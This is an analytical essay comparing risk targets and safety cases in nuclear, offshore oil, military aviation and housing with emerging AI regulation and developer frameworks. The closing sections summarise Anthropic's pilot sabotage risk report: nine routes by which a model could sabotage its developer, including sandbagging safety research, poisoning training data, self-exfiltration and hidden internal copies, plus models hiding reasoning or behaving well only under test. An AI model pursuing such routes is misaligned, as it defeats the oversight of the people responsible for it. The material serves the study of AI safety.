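Many of these assessments made plants safer even though their totals were unreliable. In the 1980s, French analysts calculated the risk of a reactor while it was running at low power or shut down, which most people had thought of as the safe periods. They found that under some conditions these periods could contribute as much to the risk of core damage as running at full power. American regulators followed up with studies of two plants, and according to Siu and colleagues, analysts around the world now accept that these periods need attention. The finding gave operators reason to be more careful when they shut a reactor down, even if the exact figure was wrong.

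Analysts also learned from accidents. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, they built detailed models of how fires spread and disable equipment, which Rasmussen's study had barely covered. When NRC researchers compared the assumed failure rates of pumps, valves and other components with operating records, the two were broadly consistent. The same was true of four of the five types of safety system they checked, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. The overall risk estimates were wrong mainly because of events outside the plant or connections between components.

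Risk rankings can be right even when the total risk estimate is wrong. If an analyst underestimates the probability of every accident by a factor of ten, the plant may wrongly pass its limit, but the most dangerous valve will still rank first. Lewis and colleagues drew this conclusion in 1978 and recommended using the method widely to direct research and inspections, but generally avoiding it for absolute probabilities unless good data existed. However, a ranking can't include an accident that nobody thought of. The reviewers were also unconvinced that Rasmussen's team had been right to treat fires and earthquakes as negligible.

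### When a target can work

Numerical targets have worked best where people could quickly find out that an estimate was wrong. For this to happen, the product must be used enough that a bad estimate soon leads to failures, and its design must stay the same long enough that past failures help predict later ones. Investigators must be able to find the cause of a failure and publish it, and someone must be able to correct every copy of the product. The failures must also be ones that society can survive.

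Chatbots meet some of these conditions better than aircraft do. Developers see so many conversations that a fault occurring once in a million replies can appear within hours. A developer can also replace a model on its own servers overnight, while an airline may need months to modify its fleet. But if the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Developers release new models every few months and adjust them in between, so a failure rate measured on one version may not apply to the next. Developers investigate most of their own incidents, and outsiders learn what the company decides to publish. Copies of a model are more alike than any two aircraft, which makes failures easier to study but also means that all the copies share the same flaws. If a developer uses one copy to monitor another, the same flaw may cause both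 to fail.

The probability of the worst harms from frontier AI is harder to estimate than the probability of a nuclear meltdown was in 1975. Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns at large commercial plants to count, but it had failure rates for pumps and valves and knew how those parts fitted together. Nobody has a list of the parts of a neural network that must fail before a model sabotages its developer. An estimate of extinction risk also could not be corrected after the event, because no one would be left to do it.

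Near misses might help regulators estimate the rate of rare accidents without waiting for them to happen. For each serious reactor incident, an NRC programme estimates the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core. If ten incidents in 100 reactor-years each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected number of accidents is 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. An AI regulator could collect cases in which an agent tried to get around its restrictions and was stopped, but it would then have to estimate how likely each attempt was to end in disaster. Reactor analysts can do this by checking which pumps were still working, whereas AI researchers have no comparable way of telling how close a model came to causing a disaster.

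## How safety cases have performed

Safety cases are harder to check against history than numerical targets. Researchers can compare a predicted core-melt frequency with the number of meltdowns, but most safety cases contain no forecast that an accident could contradict. Researchers instead have to ask whether accidents became rarer after a regulator began requiring safety cases, and whether something else could explain the change. British offshore oil is the obvious industry to examine.

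### Thirty years in the North Sea

Britain's offshore safety case regulations took effect in 1993, five years after Piper Alpha. Since the end of November 1995, a company has needed HSE's acceptance of its safety case to operate an installation in British waters.

Few people have died on the platforms since. Oil and Gas Advancement, a trade publication, reports eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15, when about 34,000 people worked offshore. That is a risk of roughly 1 in 42,000 per worker per year. The figure excludes helicopter crashes, which killed at least 27 people on flights serving the platforms in the same decade. Offshore, a trade magazine, reports that 2020 was the fifth year running without a work-related death on an installation.

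These figures are weak evidence about the kind of accident the regulations were meant to prevent. At eight deaths a decade, it would take about 209 years to match the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha in one night. Britain has had no disaster on that scale since, but it might have avoided one without the new regulations. If such disasters had continued to happen on average once every 23 years, the time between the collapse of Britain's first offshore rig in 1965 and Piper Alpha, the chance of going 30 years without another would be about 27 percent.

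Leaks are common enough to count. The industry calls an escape of oil or gas a hydrocarbon release, and a large one can feed a fire like Piper Alpha's. Unfortunately, the British counts begin only in 1992, so nobody can compare the years before the regulations with the years after. They have fallen a long way since:

| Period | Releases per year | Major releases per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2012 | 215 on average | About 10 |
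| 2018 | 112 | At least 1, with 63 releases still unclassified |
| 2022 | 77 | 0 |

The first row comes from Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp's *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, and the second from *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2019) by OEUK, the industry's trade body. The total for 2022 is from Pinsent Masons, a law firm. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* reports no major releases in any year from 2020 to 2024. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the reporting rules changed. British oil and gas production has also fallen since its peak in 1999, so there has been less oil and gas to leak.

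Acheampong and colleagues, who are economists, tried to allow for some of this. They compared releases per installation from 1995 to 2011, adjusting for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. Releases fell by 3.2 percent a year, or about 41 percent over the period. But when they also adjusted for the oil price, the estimated fall shrank to 0.8 percent a year, too small to distinguish from no change. In a second statistical model, adjusting for the oil price left the estimated fall just as large but made it too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

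Their year-by-year estimates are weaker evidence that the regulations worked. From 1995 to 2004, the rate of releases stayed between 5 percent below and 8 percent above its starting level. It then dropped, and by 2008 it was 42 percent lower. If safety cases caused this improvement, they took about ten years to have an effect. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, but this is probably a fault in the data. HRreview's *Oil and gas sector improves health and safety record* reports that the more serious releases fell from 73 to 52 in 2011/12.

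A campaign against leaks may explain the timing better. wired-gov's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2* describes how HSE and the industry worked together, with companies sharing information on the causes of leaks and inspectors concentrating on the worst installations. Other pressures worked against the campaign, and HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* warned that platforms were ageing and operators were looking for ways to cut costs. The safety case regime may have helped the campaign by giving inspectors more authority, but the release counts can't show whether it did.

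Inspectors also find more problems than the accident figures suggest. Nobody died in 2024, but HSE's inspectors gave a rating of poor or worse to 30 percent of the topics they assessed, according to Astutis, a training company. The most troublesome areas were maintenance and control of work, which includes the permit system that failed on Piper Alpha.

### What HSE's evaluation found

For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed 78 managers, most of them from 21 oil companies and rig owners. The managers strongly supported safety cases, saying the work on them had made people more aware of the risks and had directed money towards the most serious ones. They also complained about paperwork, and some doubted their own consultants' overall risk figures.

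The managers disagreed about what had caused the improvement. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. One manager called the regulations a "happy coincidence". The effects of the report and the regulations are nearly impossible to separate, because the regulations put Cullen's recommendations into law and companies had started preparing before they came in.

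The researchers also collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers. Knowing that every installation would need an accepted safety case made 72 percent of them more confident that someone was managing the risks, and only eight people less confident. But nearly a quarter thought a safety case was a list of improvements that HSE had ordered, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it, so some of their confidence was based on a mistake about who was doing the work.

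HSE had firmer evidence from thirteen safety cases that gave risk figures before and after the planned improvements. Expected deaths across the installations fell by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction.

These are the operators' own calculations, and the totals look far too high. If the thirteen installations were typical, even the lower figure would imply about 30 deaths a year across the 330 or so installations in British waters, but fewer than one person a year died there in the decade to 2015. Rare disasters could explain part of the gap, but if each killed 100 people, Britain should have had one roughly every three years. The calculations are more believable as a guide to which platforms needed work first.

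I find HSE's record of its own objections more persuasive than any of the surveys.

By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 problems that an operator had to solve before HSE would accept its safety case, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. Operators responded by fitting new equipment, looking harder for hazards and protecting escape routes better against fire. In a sample of the objections, only about 15 percent concerned management, even though Cullen had decided that management was the main issue.

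By the end of 1995, the industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on complying. HSE expected most of the benefit to come from fewer ordinary accidents, which it valued at £1.5 billion to £3.5 billion over 15 years, compared with £1.1 billion for the lower risk of a catastrophe. Nobody could yet confirm either estimate. HSE later funded a study of a related scheme, in which independent specialists check an installation's critical equipment, but the researchers could not separate the scheme's effects from those of other changes.

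### Nimrod XV230

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case, completed in 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The review called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

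Haddon-Cave reported in that review that BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open", meaning that they still needed work before anyone could claim to have them under control, and 30 percent "Unclassified". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the fatal hazard was among those nobody had dealt with properly. The project team nevertheless accepted the safety case as complete during a PowerPoint presentation.

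No engineers or aircrew from RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, helped to write the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed. They were the people most likely to know how often the aircraft leaked fuel. Nimrods had been leaking since the 1970s, and people had got used to it.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. If the people writing a safety case already assume the aircraft is safe, the work is only paperwork. But a clean record is evidence about an aircraft in its past condition and use, and both had changed by 2006. The Nimrods were old, the RAF was flying them harder, and the ministry had repeatedly postponed their retirement while it reorganised and cut its budget.

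Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and to give them a "thud factor". Some consultants had never seen the equipment they were writing about, and some firms left the writing to secretaries. Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but rarely whether the argument was right.

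The ministry should have expected these problems. Cullen had heard the same complaints at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a senior railway inspector testified that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Cullen published his findings in 2001, the year BAE started work on the Nimrod.

The design flaws that caused the Nimrod fire were decades older than the safety case, but preparing the safety case was the best chance to find them. The finished document made it less likely that anyone would look again. Haddon-Cave still wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly.

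### The well that nobody examined

A good safety case can also fail to prevent an accident if it doesn't cover the source of the danger. In August 2009, a well blew out at the Montara oil field, off north-western Australia. All 69 workers escaped, but oil and gas flowed into the Timor Sea for about ten weeks. Australia had a safety case regime modelled on Britain's, with a specialist national regulator to review safety cases.

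The operator, a subsidiary of Thailand's state oil company, was relying on cement at the bottom of the well to hold back the oil. The cement was defective, and the company misread the signs. It had planned to fit two pressure-tight caps as a backup but fitted only one. When the crew removed that cap to continue work on the well, they had no tested barrier left to hold back the oil.

The national regulator had not examined the barriers in the well. It reviewed safety cases that covered the protection of people on the installations, while a department of the Northern Territory government approved the wells. An official inquiry found that the department had given the company's plans very little scrutiny. Each regulator had a defensible view of its own job, but the weaker one was responsible for the hazard that threatened the crew.

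In 2011, Australia moved responsibility for wells to the national regulator now called NOPSEMA, which also oversees the industry's environmental plans. NOPSEMA (2026) reports that nobody died in the activities it regulated in 2025, and that injury rates were close to their lowest in five years.

### Twelve thousand buildings

Britain has since extended safety cases to housing, one of the industries Feakins and colleagues list as using them. In 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people, and Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. Anyone responsible for an occupied residential building in England that is at least 18 metres or seven storeys high must now assess the risks of fire and structural collapse, and explain in a safety case report how they are controlling those risks.

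There are about 12,500 such buildings, compared with a few hundred offshore installations. The regulator planned to assess the buildings over roughly five years, starting in 2024, which means about 2,500 a year. If each assessment took one assessor two weeks, the work would require about a hundred full-time assessors.

Those responsible for the reports are also less prepared than oil companies. Some buildings belong to large landlords with their own engineers, but others are run by companies that the residents set up. These companies will usually have to hire consultants, and reliance on consultants is how the Nimrod's operators lost touch with its safety case.

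Refusing a safety case also has less force for residential buildings than for oil platforms. HSE can stop an oil company from operating a platform until it fixes a problem. But if a landlord's report is inadequate, hundreds of people still live in the building, and the regulator can't move them all out while the landlord finds the money for repairs.

### The American decision

American investigators studied the British system closely after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010. The accident killed 11 workers and released more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate, and it reported in January 2011.

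The commission found that American regulation had not kept up with deepwater drilling. Oil companies had handed much of the critical work to contractors, but the regulator hadn't adapted its oversight. The regulator was short of money and expertise, and was supposed to promote drilling as well as police it. It had tried for years to make companies keep a documented safety management system, but it gave way to industry opposition and didn't impose the requirement until after the explosion.

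The commission recommended safety cases, starting with wells in more than 5,000 feet of water, in areas of complex geology, or in the Arctic. It also wanted stronger prescriptive rules, at least as strict as those in other oil-producing countries. It evidently didn't think an operator's argument could replace rules about how to build a well.

William Reilly, one of the commission's two chairmen, said there were five deaths per 100 million hours worked in the United States and one in the North Sea and elsewhere in Europe, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, those are annual risks of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. Deaths are hard to hide, so the gap is probably real, but the two regions differ in much more than their use of safety cases. The commission's injury figures were less trustworthy because American companies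 reported the fewest injuries of any country in its comparison despite having the highest death rate, which suggests that they were not reporting them all.

Some American critics thought the commission should not have endorsed the British system. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* attacked the endorsement because the group saw the system as too close to letting companies regulate themselves.

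The United States ultimately did not adopt safety cases offshore. The regulator made safety management systems compulsory in autumn 2010 and later added outside audits, but companies don't need its approval of the system before they drill. *Regulatory approaches*, a 2017 comparison of the British and American regimes, notes that both make companies identify hazards, assess risks and control changes to their plants, and that they differ mainly in documentation and in how the regulator reviews it. HSE found the 588 problems in the first safety cases during its review.

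A similar argument took place over American chemical plants. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, supported safety cases. The government's workplace safety research institute, NIOSH, agreed at first but later withdrew its support, according to ISHN's *NIOSH withdraws support for safety case approach to chemical facility safety*.

### Looking for the wrong evidence

Nancy Leveson published the best-known critique of safety cases in 2011. Her main complaint was confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is dangerous. She also pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work.

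A hypothetical example shows how much this bias matters. Suppose 10 out of every 100 aircraft types have a fatal flaw. If contractors write a favourable safety case for all 100, a type with a safety case still has a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous, so the safety case is no evidence that it is safe. Now suppose reviewers reject 8 of the 10 dangerous types and 9 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 83 that pass, only 2 are dangerous, or about 1 in 40. All of the improvement comes from the rejections, so a regulator that has never refused or sent back a safety case should worry that its reviews are not catching dangerous designs.

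In a review of Leveson's paper, Wilkinson agreed that rigorous evidence was missing, but argued that experienced practitioners already understood her other points and that mature regimes such as Britain's had mostly acted on them. His argument is fair to HSE's offshore assessors, who did challenge the safety cases they received. It is less convincing for Britain as a whole, because the Ministry of Defence had accepted the Nimrod safety case only six years earlier.

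The usual remedy is an independent reviewer. QinetiQ had that role for the Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave held it partly responsible for the failure because it had not done the job properly. Tim Kelly, a safety case specialist at York whom Haddon-Cave quotes, warned that organisations often have people who can build an argument but nobody with the skill to challenge it. A reviewer also needs enough time, access to the equipment and the authority to stop the project.

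Another remedy is to change what a safety case has to claim. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and listing any that aren't controlled yet. Under that rule, the Nimrod safety case would have had to list its unresolved hazards at the front. Haddon-Cave was similarly wary of drawing safety cases as trees, because the top box usually states that the system is safe and everyone then works to fill in the boxes beneath it. He had seen diagrams several yards long, and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

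His own proposed reforms mostly concerned who writes the safety case. He wanted the armed services to take the work back from contractors, give maintenance crews and operators a major part in it, and keep one short document and one list of risks for each aircraft throughout its life. These changes are sensible and would probably have helped at Kinloss. They answer Leveson's objection less well, because a squadron that wants to keep flying can also persuade itself that its aircraft is safe.

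### What researchers know

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on whether safety cases improve safety more than spending the same money in other ways. They concluded in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that "the evidence base for the value of safety cases is poor". All three work at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases comes from, so they had reason to hope for a better result.

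The main study that Habli and colleagues found, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published papers and interviews. It collected seven claims by supporters, such as that safety cases organise information better than older methods and make it clearer who is responsible. Most of the people who make these claims use safety cases for a living. Other publications describe large projects that succeeded with a safety case, but Habli and colleagues regard these accounts as little more than detailed anecdotes.

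Major accidents are too rare for a proper experiment on whether safety cases prevent them. If Britain's offshore platforms had one disaster every 23 years without safety cases, and safety cases halved that rate, researchers could test the effect by giving them to half the platforms. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 49 disasters on the platforms without safety cases and 25 on the others to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. That would take about 2,250 years.

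Researchers could instead study more frequent events, such as gas releases, or the mistakes that engineers catch while writing a safety case. Habli and colleagues want studies of how a safety case changes what people do, because a finding only that one worked for a reactor would be hard to apply to a hospital. They expect nearly every safety case to have some effect, if only because the money spent on it could have gone to something else. Even this research is difficult because few companies publish their safety cases or share data.

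The alternatives to safety cases are also poorly studied. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from a 2018 study of American rules for pipelines and offshore oil, found a lack of systematic research on which types of safety regulation work, and said that claims about their advantages are too often anecdotal. It advised regulators to choose according to the problem and their own abilities. Rules that make companies manage their own risks suit hazards that arise from how the parts of a particular plant interact, because an outside regulator may not know about those hazards. But such rules may not work if the regulator can't check the results or the companies can't do the analysis.

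### When an objection leads to a repair

The best evidence for safety cases is therefore the record of particular problems found and fixed. Offshore, an assessor who understood gas fires could read an operator's argument and object that smoke would block the escape route. The operator then had to address the problem to keep producing oil, and could do so by protecting the route. The Nimrod's reviewers didn't press their objections, and at Montara nobody asked the safety case regulator to look.

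Some of this would carry over to frontier AI. The people who train and test a model usually work for its developer, so the developer could write the safety case without relying on outside consultants. The method also suits safeguards against misuse well. An assessor can spend a month trying to get instructions for making a nerve agent out of a model, and if she succeeds, the developer can block the route she used and let her try again.

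Safety cases are much harder to apply to sabotage by the model. An assessor might object that the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. The objection could be a strong one, but no engineer knows a fix that would reliably answer it, so the developer would have to restrict what the model can do or not use it. A regulator would need to be willing to insist on that for months or years, without an accident to cite as evidence.

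Montara shows the danger of regulating too narrowly. An AI regulator that reviewed only the models a company sells would miss the ones it uses internally, perhaps to write the code for their successors. An internal model may be more capable than any on sale and may have access to the company's own computers.

AI developers would also have far less time. British oil companies had two and a half years to get their first safety cases accepted, and originally had to resubmit them every three years. A developer that releases a new model every few months would have to copy most of each safety case from the last one. Copying a section means assuming that nothing important has changed since the previous model. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case made a similar assumption about an aircraft that had flown for 30 years.

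## What AI laws and developers ask for today

British oil companies had to wait for HSE to accept their safety cases before they could operate. American and European AI laws let developers release a model without waiting for a regulator's approval. These laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage risk. They contain many figures, but none is a limit on the probability of harm.

### Estimates by any method

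The European Union comes closest to asking for a number. Its AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. Most large developers have signed a Code of Practice from July 2025 that sets out how they can comply. Signatories first draw up risk models, then estimate the "probability and severity of harm" with methods that are at least "state of the art".

The Code doesn't prescribe a method, and the 22 experts whom Jackson and colleagues brought together couldn't agree on which methods are the state of the art, so a developer could defend almost any choice. Developers don't have to produce a figure either, because the Code accepts estimates in words, bands or numbers. If two developers had identical models, one could comply by writing "moderate" and the other by writing "a 0.1 to 1 percent chance per year of at least €1 billion in damage", though only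 the second estimate could turn out to be wrong.

The signatory next sorts each risk into tiers and decides which tiers are acceptable. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. The tiers somewhat resemble HSE's three regions of risk, but each developer sets its own boundaries under the Code, whereas HSE set the boundaries itself and operators could not change them.

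The Code also comes close to requiring demonstrated understanding. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but add that this would no longer hold if someone connected the model to better hacking tools. A developer that wrote this report thoroughly would have written most of a safety case.

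### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American AI laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports that six of them have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

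| Rule | Figures in it | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10²⁵ operations used in training | Estimate risks, set tiers, justify accepting what remains |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in yearly revenue; more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage; 15 days to report an incident | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents |
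| New York's RAISE Act | $500 million in yearly revenue; 72 hours to report an incident; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | Submit to an independent audit |
| White House accord | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Form safety teams, hire auditors |

Most of these figures determine which companies the rules cover or how quickly they must act. Only California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion concern harm, and they measure its severity. A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to an incident of that size.

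Whether a risk above the death threshold counts under SB 53 then depends on whether it is "material". The risk team in the earlier example estimated a 1 in 5,000 chance per year that a model would help someone kill 1,000 people. A thousand deaths is far above the threshold, but a 1 in 5,000 chance may or may not be material. Most people would probably say that a 1 in 50 chance is material and a 1 in 50 million chance isn't. SB 53 doesn't set a cutoff between them, and in practice the developer makes the first guess.

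A developer also writes the framework that California holds it to. The state can fine a large developer for breaking the promises it publishes, so a company that promises little runs little risk of a fine. The fines are also small. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation equals 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

The audits could be the most demanding requirement, depending on what the auditors check. Without a legal limit on risk, the obvious standard is the developer's own framework, so an audit could confirm that a company followed its procedures perfectly even if those procedures were lax. The White House standards for internal controls might help, but "internal controls" usually means arrangements such as who must sign a decision and who checks the signature, and a company can do all of this well and still accept too much danger.

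### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would give the government power to stop a model. Politico obtained the draft in October 2026, and Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes its definition of catastrophic risk. The wording is nearly identical to California's, including the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" and the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

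Under the draft, federal officials could issue a "blocking order" against a model only after showing that the threat was "imminent" and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The bill would also stop states from enforcing tougher safety laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the conditions an "absurdly high bar" and thought the bill would leave people less safe than no bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the thresholds came directly from California law and that the government would keep its other powers. He conceded that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds.

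Cimino is right about where the figures come from, but Anthropic uses them for a different purpose. In California, they determine which dangers a developer must write about, so if the threshold is too high, the public misses some documents it might have wanted to read. In the draft bill, they help determine when the government may intervene.

A severity threshold is a poor test of when officials should act. Suppose officials think a model has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people next year. That is 10,000 expected deaths, but they might struggle to call the threat imminent. If a model were certain to kill 40 people next week, the threat would be imminent, but the deaths alone would not meet the threshold of more than 50 people killed or injured, or a billion dollars' worth of damage. An official with a probability limit could at least compare the two cases.

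### What the developers promise

The laws rely heavily on developers' own frameworks, so the actual thresholds are in those documents. OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers what Californian and European law require. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation.

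The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches a "critical capability level". xAI, now part of SpaceX, published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 that sets cut-offs on particular tests. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Framework | What triggers a decision | What the developer has to show |
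|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | High or Critical capability | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance | Three tiers of capability for most risks | Remaining risk within "acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Safety case that risks are "manageable" |
| xAI | Test scores | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries; dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK |
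| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research | Risk report arguing that the risk is low |

Only xAI's row contains failure rates. One is for MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict what it believes when a user pressures it. A model that lied in 49 of 100 such tests would pass. The limit on restricted queries, which ask about things like biological weapons, is lower, but an attacker can ask more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently 1 time in 20, someone who tried 14 wordings would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. Outsiders can easily check these cut-offs, which is an advantage, but xAI would still have to explain why a model that passes them is safe.

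OpenAI's descriptions of its tiers contain almost no quantities, although it says the system "quantifies" a model's abilities related to biological and other weapons. In the first tier, a model gives "minimal advantage" over public information. In the second, it gives a novice "meaningful" help with making a known biological or chemical threat. In the third, it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. Apart from the tier numbers, the only figure is 2021, the year OpenAI uses as its baseline for the tools a novice had.

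OpenAI estimates the "severity and probability" of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. However, its published tiers describe what a model can do without specifying an acceptable probability of harm. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, after weighing test results, expert opinion and outside evaluations.

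This does leave room for sensible caution. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It also assumes that users will eventually find more capability in a model than its testers did. Both practices put the burden of proof on the developer, roughly as a nuclear regulator would.

Some developers have said they can't yet quantify these risks. Meta wrote in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 that evaluation science was not "sufficiently robust as to provide definitive quantitative metrics" of how risky a system is. OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation.

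### Nine ways to sabotage the future

The best evidence of what developers understand is in the arguments they have written about particular models. In October 2025 Anthropic published a 60-page case that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Sam Bowman, who worked on the case at Anthropic, believes it was the first that any frontier developer had written about losing control of a model (Bowman 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*).

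He and his colleagues started by listing ways in which sabotage by a model could set up a later disaster. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives all nine, which in plainer words are:

1. doing safety research badly on purpose, across many projects
2. sabotaging particular safety projects
3. hiding weaknesses in code for a future misaligned model to use
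4. poisoning the training data of future models
5. leaking information to damage the developer
6. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
7. keeping an unauthorised copy running inside the company
8. sabotaging research at other large AI developers
9. sabotaging decisions in major governments

Anthropic then made three general claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, even when told to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

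In the seventh route, Opus 4 would keep a secret copy of itself running. To do this, it would have to be inclined to try, complete a long series of steps without a serious mistake, and cover its tracks. Each claim describes something that makes one of these harder. Anthropic added the safeguards that applied to each route, estimated how strong each one was, and argued in a few pages that the remaining risk was low. Its evidence included capability tests, a trial audit of the model's values, the model's behaviour in real use, and trials with models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

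The verdict, in the company's announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, was that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

### What the reviewers found

Anthropic had a separate internal team check the case and write a critique. It also brought in METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR read the unredacted version, questioned staff, and asked Anthropic to confirm in writing the assumptions the argument depended on.

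METR agreed with the conclusion but only "mostly" agreed with the second and third claims. Its main worry was that Opus 4 might follow a bad goal by something like instinct, without stating it in its written reasoning. For example, a model could give slightly worse answers whenever a question concerns AI safety, and researchers would find no sign of plotting in its reasoning. METR thought this was unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model was too limited to do much with such a goal.

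METR also had smaller objections. Anthropic had cited how easily malicious prompts could trick Opus 4 as evidence that it was bad at complex work, but METR thought the two were almost unrelated. METR also suspected that an expensive enough setup, perhaps one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, could get the model through many hour-long software tasks. The limit of "tens of minutes" may therefore have depended partly on the budget.

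An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, because Anthropic fixed many of the problems during the review. The same process worked for HSE's offshore assessors, but they operated on a much larger scale and could refuse to accept a safety case.

METR criticized Anthropic for not identifying the critical evidence, meaning the findings that would change the verdict if they were wrong. The same criticism applies to nearly every document of this kind. In the padlock argument for the oil platform pump, a spare key would clearly invalidate the case. But when a case makes dozens of claims without indicating which ones matter, a reader who finds a false one can't tell whether it changes the verdict.

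### Who gets paged

Bowman had planned a simpler argument with three independent parts: the model would be too weak for catastrophic sabotage, it would have no tendency to attempt it, and Anthropic would catch any attempt. He found that none was good enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malice, but he couldn't rule out that something unusual in one conversation might push a model out of its normal character. Neither Anthropic nor any other frontier developer had all the monitoring it would need to catch sabotage.

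The team broke the argument into a few dozen smaller claims. Most of the work was finding out how Anthropic itself operated, including who would see the model do something odd, whom they would tell, whether anyone would be paged, and how fast they would respond. The team talked to hundreds of people to find out, and discovered that an obscure problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered for two or three of the nine routes.

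I would count this as the strongest evidence that writing such a case produces understanding.

It is very close to what Cullen wanted from oil companies after Piper Alpha. Anthropic's understanding of the model itself is much weaker. Two of its three general claims were about what Opus 4 couldn't do, and such claims stop being true as models improve. The third, about the model's goals, rested mainly on observing its behavior, which is weak evidence about a model that can detect when it is being observed. This safety case also began with a finished model, whereas Feakins and colleagues wanted safety cases to begin during design.

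The case also came late, because it took about six months to produce. Opus 4 was released in May 2025, and users had the model for five months before anyone published the argument that it was safe. Anthropic described the exercise as practice, and Bowman expected later reports to be faster. He avoided the term "safety case" in the report because in other fields it suggests rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, and he said "AI safety is not there yet."

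### From "very low" to "low"

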